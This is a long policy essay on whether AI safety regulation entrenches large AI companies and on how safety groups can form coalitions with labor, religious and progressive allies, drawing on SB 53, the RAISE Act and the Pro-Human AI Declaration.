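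Regulators have their own reasons to go along. Yandle thought they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because such rules are easy to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. But a uniform rule is often hardest on small companies. He also thought such rules are difficult to repeal once a political bargain has produced them, although new technology can undermine them, as satellites and microwave links did to AT&T's telephone monopoly. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called the theory crude, but by then economists and lawyers had used it to explain policies ranging from antitrust to the North American Free Trade Agreement.

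In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. He casts people who fear extinction as the Baptists. The bootleggers are AI executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and kept out startups and open-source projects. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger.

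The act didn't necessarily cause the banks' growth, since several of them had grown by buying failing rivals during the crisis, before Congress passed it. Andreessen also has a financial interest in light regulation, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups that would benefit from it. He concedes that questioning people's motives doesn't settle whether they are right.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar complaint in a 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He accuses big AI companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to block free open-source projects that compete with them, and compares them to oil companies that spread fear of nuclear power. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He is harsher on groups that survey the public to find messages that turn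 people against AI. A broad alliance looks to Ng like a coalition choosing arguments for their effect, so a safety group that takes up water use or layoffs may lose the benefit of the doubt he gives to sincere believers.

### One compliance bill, three developers

Safety rules can entrench large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A safety plan takes about as long to write for a model with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to publish a plan, test its models and hire outside evaluators, at a cost of $5 million a year. A second version might apply those duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and give the rest lighter ones that cost $100,000.

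| Developer's annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone equally | Cost with the $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% of revenue | 0.5% |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Under the first version, the startup pays a share of its revenue a thousand times as large as the giant's. Under the second, no company pays more than about 1 percent of its revenue. With the threshold, the giant still has an advantage over a company just above it, but the advantage is too small to matter much.

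These costs are invented, but the estimated costs of complying with the European Union's AI Act could hurt a startup. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17 percent of the cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types. The 17 percent figure applies to systems the EU considers high-risk, such as hiring software, not to frontier models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the broader claim that governments must give up safety oversight to keep AI companies competitive.

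American frontier laws all have size thresholds, although they measure size differently.

| Law | Models covered | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Every developer of such a model |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers above a spending threshold for computing |
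| RAISE Act, final version | Over 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue over $500 million |

By a rough calculation, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip. The same run costs about $35 million on chips that are four times as fast and rent for the same price. Because of its $100 million test, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered the first model but not the second. SB 53 covers both, so it will reach smaller and smaller companies as chips improve.

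But *California SB 53* (2025) requires little of small frontier developers. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a full safety plan and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's thresholds.

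New York moved in the same direction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The lower fine helps the largest companies most, because a company with $20 billion in revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The law firm Davis Polk notes that large developers must also share the cost of running the New York office that administers the act. If the office divides its costs equally rather than in proportion to revenue, a company just above the threshold will pay the same amount as one forty times its size.

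Revenue thresholds protect competition better than they protect the public. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and raised billions of dollars while saying it would sell no product until it had built superintelligence. A company like that could train an extremely dangerous model with no revenue, and California would not require a safety plan or summaries of internal risks from it. A threshold based on spending would cover it. Safety advocates who accepted the revenue test therefore gave up some safety to avoid burdening startups, which is the opposite of what Andreessen's theory predicts.

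Extending these duties to companies that adapt other developers' models would be riskier for competition. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could push some of these companies, often startups, out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) argues that regulating only general-purpose developers leaves anyone who builds a dangerous application unregulated, while regulating only application builders burdens the "little guy" and may miss the companies with the most influence over the technology.

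### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can concentrate a technology market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the use of outside services, such as advertising and visitor analytics, on more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer of these services for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep big providers than small ones, so concentration among providers rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

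Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. Four equal companies give a score of 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. A 17 percent rise would raise 0.25 to about 0.29, which is noticeable but far from a monopoly. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The researchers counted which services appeared on websites, so they didn't measure each provider's revenue.

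Other studies found modest costs overall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one in which technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 percent. In another, companies stored 26 percent less data, but their production costs rose by less than 1 percent. The paper considers the effect on small companies the most robust finding and recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as the American frontier laws already do.

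The GDPR covered small companies as well as large ones, so its effects probably overstate what a law like SB 53 would do. But thresholds may not prevent everything that happened in Europe. The websites chose which providers to keep, and a nervous website owner will tend to keep a familiar one. Similarly, a hospital's lawyers might prefer to buy an AI system from a giant company whose models an outside auditor has checked than from a startup that the law exempts from audits. The exemption would then hurt the startup.

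### Capture without new barriers

Andreessen fears that companies will capture AI regulation by making it too strict, but researchers tend to worry that companies will make it too weak. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen said companies gain influence by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy.

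Companies can influence regulation without bribing anyone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who don't understand a technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules rather than asked for new barriers. It also names others who could capture an AI regulator, including doctors, lawyers and media companies whose income AI threatens. Some of these are the non-safety critics safety advocates might ally with.

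The history of the RAISE Act fits the researchers' worry better than Andreessen's. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. But none of this research measures how safety rules affect competition among AI companies, and nobody could measure that yet because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

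### Who can pay for training data?

Copyright licensing favors companies with money even more clearly than safety rules do. A license for a large archive can cost a startup as much as it costs a large company. OpenAI's 2024 deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Anthropic could afford its $1.5 billion book settlement, but a startup facing the same bill would have closed. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, closed while fighting Thomson Reuters in court.

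Large companies have two further advantages. Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Instagram, so they can train on material that users have already given them permission to use. Companies that trained models before courts or legislatures settled the rules also keep those models, and can use them to generate training data for the next ones. If a strict licensing law passed today, new competitors would have to pay for material that the leading companies used without paying.

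Rights holders reply that startups already have to pay for chips and engineers, and that nobody argues Nvidia should give chips away to promote competition. They also argue that free copying favors the companies with the most computing power, because those companies gain most from free data. And a license fee can be a share of revenue. American radio stations pay songwriters' organizations a percentage of their revenue, so a small station pays much less than a large one. If AI developers paid 2 percent of revenue for a shared license, a company with $20 million in revenue would owe $400,000, and one with $20 billion would owe $400 million.

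This last reply is the most convincing, but it depends on rights holders agreeing to sell that way. A publisher can often earn more from one exclusive contract with a large AI company than from small payments by fifty startups. Artists who want the right to refuse permission altogether can't join a scheme that licenses everyone's work automatically. A safety group that cares about competition could support a shared license with fees based on revenue while staying out of campaigns for strict permission rules.

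### The value of a finished data center

A data center moratorium could entrench large companies by making computing power scarcer and existing data centers more valuable. New York City restricted supply in a similar way in the 1930s, when it limited the number of taxi licenses. By 2014 a license sold for more than $1 million, and license owners had become some of the strongest defenders of the limit, much as Yandle's theory would predict. Competition from Uber and similar companies then destroyed most of the licenses' value.

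If a national ban pushed the price of renting a chip from $2 to $3 an hour, a startup that rents 10,000 chips all year would pay about $88 million more. A company that owns its chips would pay nothing extra and could rent out any it didn't need at the higher price. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own a large share of the world's AI chips, so they would be the most likely to benefit. Sanders's bill would strengthen this effect by also banning upgrades to existing data centers, which would prevent a smaller owner from expanding on its own site.

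Local opposition may favor large companies even without a national ban. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders observe that the projects opponents defeat are mostly speculative and at an early stage, while well-funded developers get through. When officials in Saline, a Michigan township of about 3,000 people, rejected a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build it, whereas a small developer might have given up.

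However, the big companies don't behave as though bans help them. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, reports that the group's first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centers. These three want to build far more than they already have, so they would probably lose more from a freeze than they gained from higher prices. A freeze would also take away one of the leaders' main advantages, their ability to raise tens of billions of dollars for the next data center. Competitors that find more efficient methods could then catch up. The result would depend on how long the freeze lasted, since high prices hurt renters immediately but better methods take time to find.

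### Which companies backed which rules?

If safety rules protected the largest AI companies, we would expect those companies to support them. Sam Altman seemed to confirm this in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Andreessen published his essay three weeks later. But when California legislators wrote a safety bill, OpenAI opposed it and said that the federal government should handle the issue.

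| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Mildly favorable after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU standards instead | Called the signed law a positive step | Critical |
| Federal preemption | Opposed unless Congress passes stronger rules | Favored | Favored | Favored |

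Google also objected to SB 1047. Elon Musk supported it, although he owned xAI, a frontier developer it would have covered. After Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favor of it. Most large developers have fought strict rules and accepted mild ones, as companies usually do when rules hurt them more than they help.

But a company can fight a rule and still benefit from it. Google and Facebook lobbied against parts of the GDPR, then gained market share after the law took effect. It may have cost them money but cost their smaller competitors more. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 is good evidence that they didn't write it for their own benefit, but it is little help in judging whether the bill would have entrenched them.

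One company may also gain an advantage over the others. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, so a new rule would cost it less than it would cost a rival with a small safety team. Schneier and Sanders suspect that Anthropic wants regulation that suits its image as the vendor most concerned with ethics and compliance. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, quotes the former diplomat James Lewis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

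The cost of testing is too small to give Anthropic much of an advantage over OpenAI or Google, but delay could matter more. If the government held back a rival's model for two months and approved Anthropic's at once, Anthropic could win customers who would be slow to switch back. Safety advocates should therefore look closely at who would approve models and how, and be wary of any approval process designed around one company's methods.

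Some of the regulation Anthropic has asked for could hurt it badly. Anthropic (2026) wants governments to be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power would be most likely to affect whichever company had the most capable model, and Anthropic had recently limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find thousands of serious software flaws. But like its competitors, Anthropic prefers rules it has helped to write. In 2024 it objected to a provision of SB 1047 that would have let California penalize a company before any harm occurred, and legislators narrowed the provision.

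### The money on both sides

The money in AI politics comes from a small number of people and companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the midterms. That total includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents.

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes strict regulation, received $25 million each from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, according to Gage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the network planned to spend $125 million this year. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) describes its aims as blocking state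 AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. Gage notes that the network also believes regulation entrenches incumbents, although OpenAI, whose president helped fund the network, is itself an incumbent.

OpenAI has tried to separate itself from the network. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that the Brockmans had been expected to give another $25 million, but Brockman told staff in June he had no plans to do so because the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction". The company wrote that no outside political group speaks for it. A group of OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, one of the populist groups on the other side.

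Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February and another $20 million in July. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first donation, it denied that it was trying to hold back smaller developers and said that transparency rules should apply only to companies with the most powerful models. It also says that the group may not use either donation to influence elections. That limit matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education, the group can spend other donors' money on campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites election filings showing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC network.

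Public First Action doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) was published at the end of June, before Anthropic's second donation. Anthropic had provided about a quarter of the money by then, and its share would have been no more than about 40 percent even with the second donation, in July. Anthropic employees may have given some of the rest.

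The two super PAC networks spent a combined $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge, including $21.3 million on the Manhattan race that Alex Bores lost. A voter there could reasonably have concluded that two AI companies were fighting over who would regulate them. Schneier and Sanders think both sides benefit from that impression because it makes their products look powerful.

Allies who take no money from AI companies could help safety groups here. CalCompute, the public computing service that Economic Security California Action wanted from SB 1047, would help researchers and startups who can't afford their own chips, so it would be hard to mistake for a favor to Anthropic.

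### Developers who give their models away

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. These developers often offer the cheapest alternative to the largest companies, and safety rules can burden them in a way that exempting low-revenue companies would not fix. They cannot withdraw published weights after discovering a danger, as a company can with a model kept on its own servers, so a cautious regulator will demand more evidence of safety before release.

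SB 1047 would have allowed open release, but the original developer could have remained responsible for modified copies. The supporters' page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, says developers could publish any covered model after conducting safety tests and reasonably judging the risk. Anyone who then modified the model, spending more than $10 million and using enough computing power, would have become responsible for the new version. For smaller modifications, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause a catastrophe. If a startup spent $2 million adapting one of Meta's models, Meta could still have had to answer for the result. A closed company could reduce that risk by controlling who modified its model and how.

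SB 53 is much less restrictive for developers that publish their model weights. It requires large companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights, so publishing weights isn't a violation. A startup that modifies a published model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

The other two routes affect open developers differently. A license fee based on revenue would be zero for a model given away free, so rights holders would probably demand a minimum payment, which a university or volunteer group might not be able to afford. A data center moratorium would make training more expensive for open developers who rent their chips. But it could also increase demand for their models, because people can run small ones on their own computers when data center space is scarce.

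Anthropic's other requests could also help American companies that keep their model weights private. It wants tighter export controls on chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. Schneier and Sanders describe Chinese labs as leaders in making advanced models smaller and cheaper to run, and these labs often publish their weights. Both measures have serious national security arguments behind them, but they would also weaken some of Anthropic's strongest low-cost competitors.

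Ng's complaint is hardest to answer for models that really are dangerous. If a published model could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that kept its weights private would protect both the public and the companies that keep their models closed. Evidence that those companies profited wouldn't show that the law was wrong. Regulators would have to test the model, and a safety group that wanted skeptics to trust the result would need testers who weren't paid by Anthropic or its competitors.

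## How can groups cooperate without adopting each other's programs?

A safety group can work with a teachers' union without taking a position on class sizes, and the union doesn't have to believe that AI might kill everyone. Some groups have tried to limit what they commit to by agreeing on one demand, and others by signing a long list of principles. They can also stay separate and work together only on particular bills. These approaches leave most of the disagreement unresolved, so a lot depends on what happens when it comes up again.

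### Agreeing on a law but not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" in the 1990s, partly to explain how judges with different philosophies can decide a case together. People might support a law protecting endangered species because they think animals have rights, because they worry about ecosystems, or because a rare plant might contain a useful drug. They can pass the law without settling which reason is right.

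Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept a principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but this doesn't settle the argument about abortion. Agreement on principles is usually easier to reach but much less useful for drafting a bill.

Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted researchers who study AI's present harms to cooperate on policy with researchers who worry about its long-term dangers. They think this kind of agreement makes sense when nobody is likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their examples include limits on military AI, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and rules for systems that manipulate what people see and believe. One supporter of such rules might worry about advertisers and another about a government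 that could lock in its values forever, but both could vote to make the people behind these systems identify themselves.

Stix and Maas take some encouragement from the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists agreed on concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited the missiles. By contrast, nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to influence how governments handled their field. But both groups were experts, who persuade officials partly by not looking like interest groups. Politicians listen to interest groups such as unions and churches because their members vote.

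Stix and Maas also warn that these agreements can be brittle. The partners haven't debated their reasons, so they may not know where their agreement ends. Suppose a privacy group and a safety group both support outside audits of AI companies. The auditors then ask to read users' conversations to look for people trying to build weapons. The safety group wants to let them, the privacy group is appalled, and the two groups discover their disagreement during a hearing.

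They call such an agreement a stopgap because a quick deal on one policy can end a conversation that might have led both sides to a better policy. They also warn against agreements that are too vague to enact. A legislator can enact a certification scheme with named safety tests, but not a statement that developers should be responsible. Partners who settle for the vague statement stop arguing about their differences but get no policy.

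### One demand

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, released in October 2025, comes close to what Sunstein had in mind. Its only demand is a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Signers didn't have to choose among the worries mentioned in the introduction, which range from people losing their economic value to human extinction. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the first signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates.

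A statement this short is hard to dilute because there are no other items to trade it against. PauseAI US relies on the same principle when it requires its members to accept its solution, whatever their worries are. But signers don't have to do much, and Bannon doesn't have to spend any money or airtime on the statement. The statement also leaves the hardest question open, since nobody has specified how many scientists make a consensus or how the public would show its support.

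The long list of signatures shows that the demand appeals to people well outside AI safety. It has also reached Congress. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in early September 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had many other reasons to propose the bill, so the statement may have had little influence on his decision.

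### Thirty-three principles

The institute then tried something much broader, gathering about 90 people in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026. Attendees didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar had produced 23 principles that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed, but Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, had since noticed that companies tended to dominate any meeting they attended.

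In *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson recounts that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, opened by describing a "race to replace" people with machines. Participants then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power or erode freedom and privacy, and what it would do to human dignity. Aguirre wanted them to finish with a declaration.

They agreed on the principles with little trouble. Even the least popular one won the approval of 94 percent of those present, all but about five of 90 people. The institute had made agreement more likely by choosing the guests and developing the text in earlier workshops. Still, the ease of the agreement surprised Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who is now at Humans First. Javorsky kept hearing people say that they would not "have the luxury" of debating other issues if they got this one wrong, which is very close to the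 urgency that Stix and Maas thought such an agreement needs.

The institute published the declaration on March 4. The table sorts its 33 principles by how closely they relate to catastrophic risk.

| Main concern | Principles | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Control of powerful AI | 7 | Human control (two principles), a conditional ban on superintelligence, off-switches, no self-replicating or self-improving systems, review of highly autonomous systems before development, no irreversible loss of humanity's options |
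| Shared by safety advocates and other critics | 9 | Legal liability (three principles), honesty about capabilities, independent standards, explanations of failures, limits on companies' influence over rules, no exemptions or bailouts, trustworthiness |
| Other concerns | 17 | Protection of children and families, labels on AI content, limits on addictive chatbots, privacy, free speech, shared prosperity, no monopolies, no legal personhood for AI, professional duties |

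Some of these placements are debatable. For example, some safety advocates would move legal personhood to the first row, because they fear an AI that could own property and hire people.

Only about a fifth of the principles deal directly with control of powerful AI, but those are some of the most demanding in the document. The one on superintelligence repeats the October statement almost word for word. Another is that nobody should design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve", which goes much further than California's or New York's frontier AI law.

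Safety advocates got less on testing. The principle on testing before release applies to chatbots and lists suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness and personal crises as harms, but not weapons or models that escape their developers' control. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, considers child safety the most promising way to win a testing requirement that could later cover wider risks, according to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. Britain's Online Safety Act gives this idea some support, since the government later extended it to chatbots. But a testing law could also stop at mental health and still satisfy the principle.

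### Who signed, and what they agreed to

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 people and 313 organizations. The main signatories come from very different parts of American politics:

- **Labor:** the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute.
- **Religious and conservative groups:** the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, along with Bannon and Beck.
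- **Progressives:** Public Citizen, Progressive Democrats of America and the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader.
- **Technology:** Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the Signal Foundation.

Whittaker's name is the most surprising because she co-founded the AI Now Institute, a leading AI ethics organization. Few people from that tradition have signed a call for a ban on superintelligence.

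The ratified text of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) made it easier for people like her to sign, because signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The institute alone signed the preamble, which contains the language about a race to replace humans. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute handled disagreement differently, by attaching a statement with eight demands of its own, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, and a reminder that the technology has limitations. This let the labor group keep its program without making the Future of Life Institute adopt it, and other coalitions could easily do the same.

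But loose wording also lets people sign whose plans seem to conflict with the text. Mustafa Suleyman signed, although in November 2025 he had announced a Microsoft team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He says that people would stay in control of it, so he may see no contradiction. A safety advocate who wants to ban such projects would read the same principle differently. The institute had excluded AI companies from its January meeting, but Suleyman, one of the industry's best-known executives, was among the signatories at least two months later.

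The declaration is too vague in most places by Stix and Maas's standard. Perhaps a dozen of the principles are specific enough to draft a law from, including those on off-switches, labels and criminal penalties for executives. A legislator could do very little with the principle that AI development should "prioritize solving real problems". The document also omits data centers and mentions copyright only in the labor group's attachment, although both are among the subjects that matter most to many allies.

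The Future of Life Institute also tested the principles on the public. In its *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. The institute reports on the declaration's website that 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. That four-point gap is much smaller than the gap between these subjects in polls where people rank their worries. Voters will support a ban when offered one, but a coalition also has to decide which demand to give up in a negotiation, and the declaration contains no procedure for that.

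### Sanders and Bannon

On September 15, 2026, the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and several hundred people came. Sanders and Bannon spoke, as did Alex Bores, who had lost his congressional primary that summer. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was also on the program, according to Curi's *Scoop* (2026).

*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes how Sanders and Bannon shared an enemy but disagreed about almost everything that should happen next. Sanders told AI executives to stop pouring money into super PACs, and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology first, then regulate AI at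 home.

These positions are more compatible than they sound. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it. But Sanders needs China's consent, and a new embargo could make that harder to get. If Bannon insists on the embargo first, he may never reach the part of his plan that Sanders supports.

Bannon and Sanders also disagreed about who should act. Bannon preferred executive action because he expected legislation to be too complicated and slow, while Sanders looked to Congress, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). Both routes are difficult, because executive action depends on a president who has ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws, and legislation depends on winning Republican votes in the Senate.

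The assembly is good evidence that a broad coalition doesn't always push catastrophic risk aside. Janssen (2026) reports in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that Casar received some of the day's loudest applause when he said, "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control." Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The timing is weak evidence that the assembly influenced her, because AI researchers had been issuing alarming warnings for a week and Sanders and Casar had announced their bill before the event. Janssen was also unsure how the enthusiasm would turn into concrete action.

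### What the coalition has done since March

Much of the work since the declaration has concerned present harms. Five days after publishing it, the Future of Life Institute announced a partnership with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, to create a training course for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute is also spending up to $8 million on a five-state advertising campaign that it launched in February.

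Some partners promote the declaration for their own reasons. In *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), the campaign group Ekō asks the public to sign the declaration on the grounds that billionaires are using AI to spy on people, addict children and raise energy bills. Ekō refers briefly to "runaway AI" but doesn't explain what that means. Partners who agree on a text for different reasons are free to promote it in their own way. But a politician who receives Ekō's signatures can't tell how many signers have thought about losing control of AI.

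The clearest sign of dilution came from the institute itself. Two days after the midterms, its head of US policy declared in *Statement* (Kleinman 2026) that the pro-human movement was winning. He accused AI companies of peddling companions to children, replacing workers and forcing data centers, which the 33 principles don't mention, on communities that didn't want them. He didn't mention superintelligence or extinction. One short statement isn't much evidence, and in late September the institute had called for immediate limits on AI that improves itself. Still, Kleinman talked about the complaints voters already had, and no ally had made him leave out superintelligence.

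So far, the institute has prevented dilution mainly by staying in charge. It invited the participants, oversaw the drafting, paid for the poll and organized the assembly. It will find this harder in the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre co-founded with four other people. The coalition has more than 50 member organizations and aims to make AI "safe, democratized, and fair". Its projects include coordinating policy, designing AI systems and encouraging businesses to buy better ones, and none of these is specifically about superintelligence. The institute is one of five organizations on the coalition's steering committee, so it will have to argue for its priorities every time the committee meets.

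Staying in charge also has drawbacks for the institute. It has to pay for most of the work, and partners may come to see the declaration as the institute's project rather than theirs. As a charity, it also can't endorse candidates. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped draft the declaration, hopes that lawmakers will be nervous when unions, churches and conservatives all make the same demand. Lawmakers will be more nervous if they think those groups will campaign against them, but the declaration doesn't commit anyone to do that.

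### Separate organizations

Leicht would avoid a common platform and rely on narrow organizations, which he thinks would be harder for advocates of other causes to capture. These organizations could help each other in one policy fight and stay out of the next. A scandal in one would do less damage to safety researchers, because the public wouldn't think of it as an AI safety group.

Encode, the youth group Leicht offers as a model, is an encouraging case for safety advocates because it moved toward catastrophic risk, whereas Leicht fears that movements will drift away from it. Sneha Revanur founded the group in 2020, as a California high school student, to fight a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms. It focused first on bias and fairness, then took up frontier AI and co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

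Encode is an odd model for narrow organizations, however. It speaks for one group of people, but it has worked on bail algorithms, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and frontier models. An organization that worked only on abuse images would not have helped with SB 53. Encode's success may also depend on unusually capable leaders, and one example can't show whether other groups would do as well.

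Its identity as a youth group hasn't kept opponents from asking who is behind it, either. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information about whether Musk was funding the group. Encode said he wasn't. Leicht himself warns that politicians dismiss public support when they can trace it to safety donors, so his proposal could backfire if those donors quietly set up a string of narrow groups. An existing union that decides for itself to campaign on AI is much safer, though safety advocates have less control over its demands.

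Under Leicht's plan, nobody expects the other organizations to ask for tests of frontier models. A safety group would still have to write its own bills and then find partners for each.

### One bill at a time

An alliance for a single bill requires the least commitment from its members. They support or oppose the bill and stop working together after the vote, as the opponents of preemption did after the Senate voted 99 to 1. A safety group can read the bill before it joins and leave if someone removes the part it cares about. It doesn't have to decide whether it agrees with its partners about copyright or electricity prices.

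Stix and Maas also recommend this kind of agreement, because it concerns a concrete policy. Laws passed or blocked are better evidence than signatures, although it is often hard to tell how much any ally contributed to them. The main drawback is that organizers have to start again with every bill. Partners don't develop much loyalty, and one can leave as soon as it gets what it wants.

Safety groups could reduce that risk by discussing it at the start. Suppose a parents' group, a nurses' union and a safety group support a bill with age checks for chatbots, human review of medical decisions and outside testing of frontier models. Each could write down which changes would make it withdraw its support. The parents might discover that the safety group would oppose the bill if it lost the testing, and the nurses might admit that they would not oppose it. The meeting would be uncomfortable, but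 the partners would learn where their agreement ends before a senator tries to change the bill.

If a large union won't promise to hold out for the testing requirement, a small safety group could ask for less, such as a phone call before the union accepts a compromise. The deal between Senators Blackburn and Cruz on state AI laws lasted only about a day. When negotiations move that fast, a few hours' warning could give a safety group time to find another senator or offer new wording.
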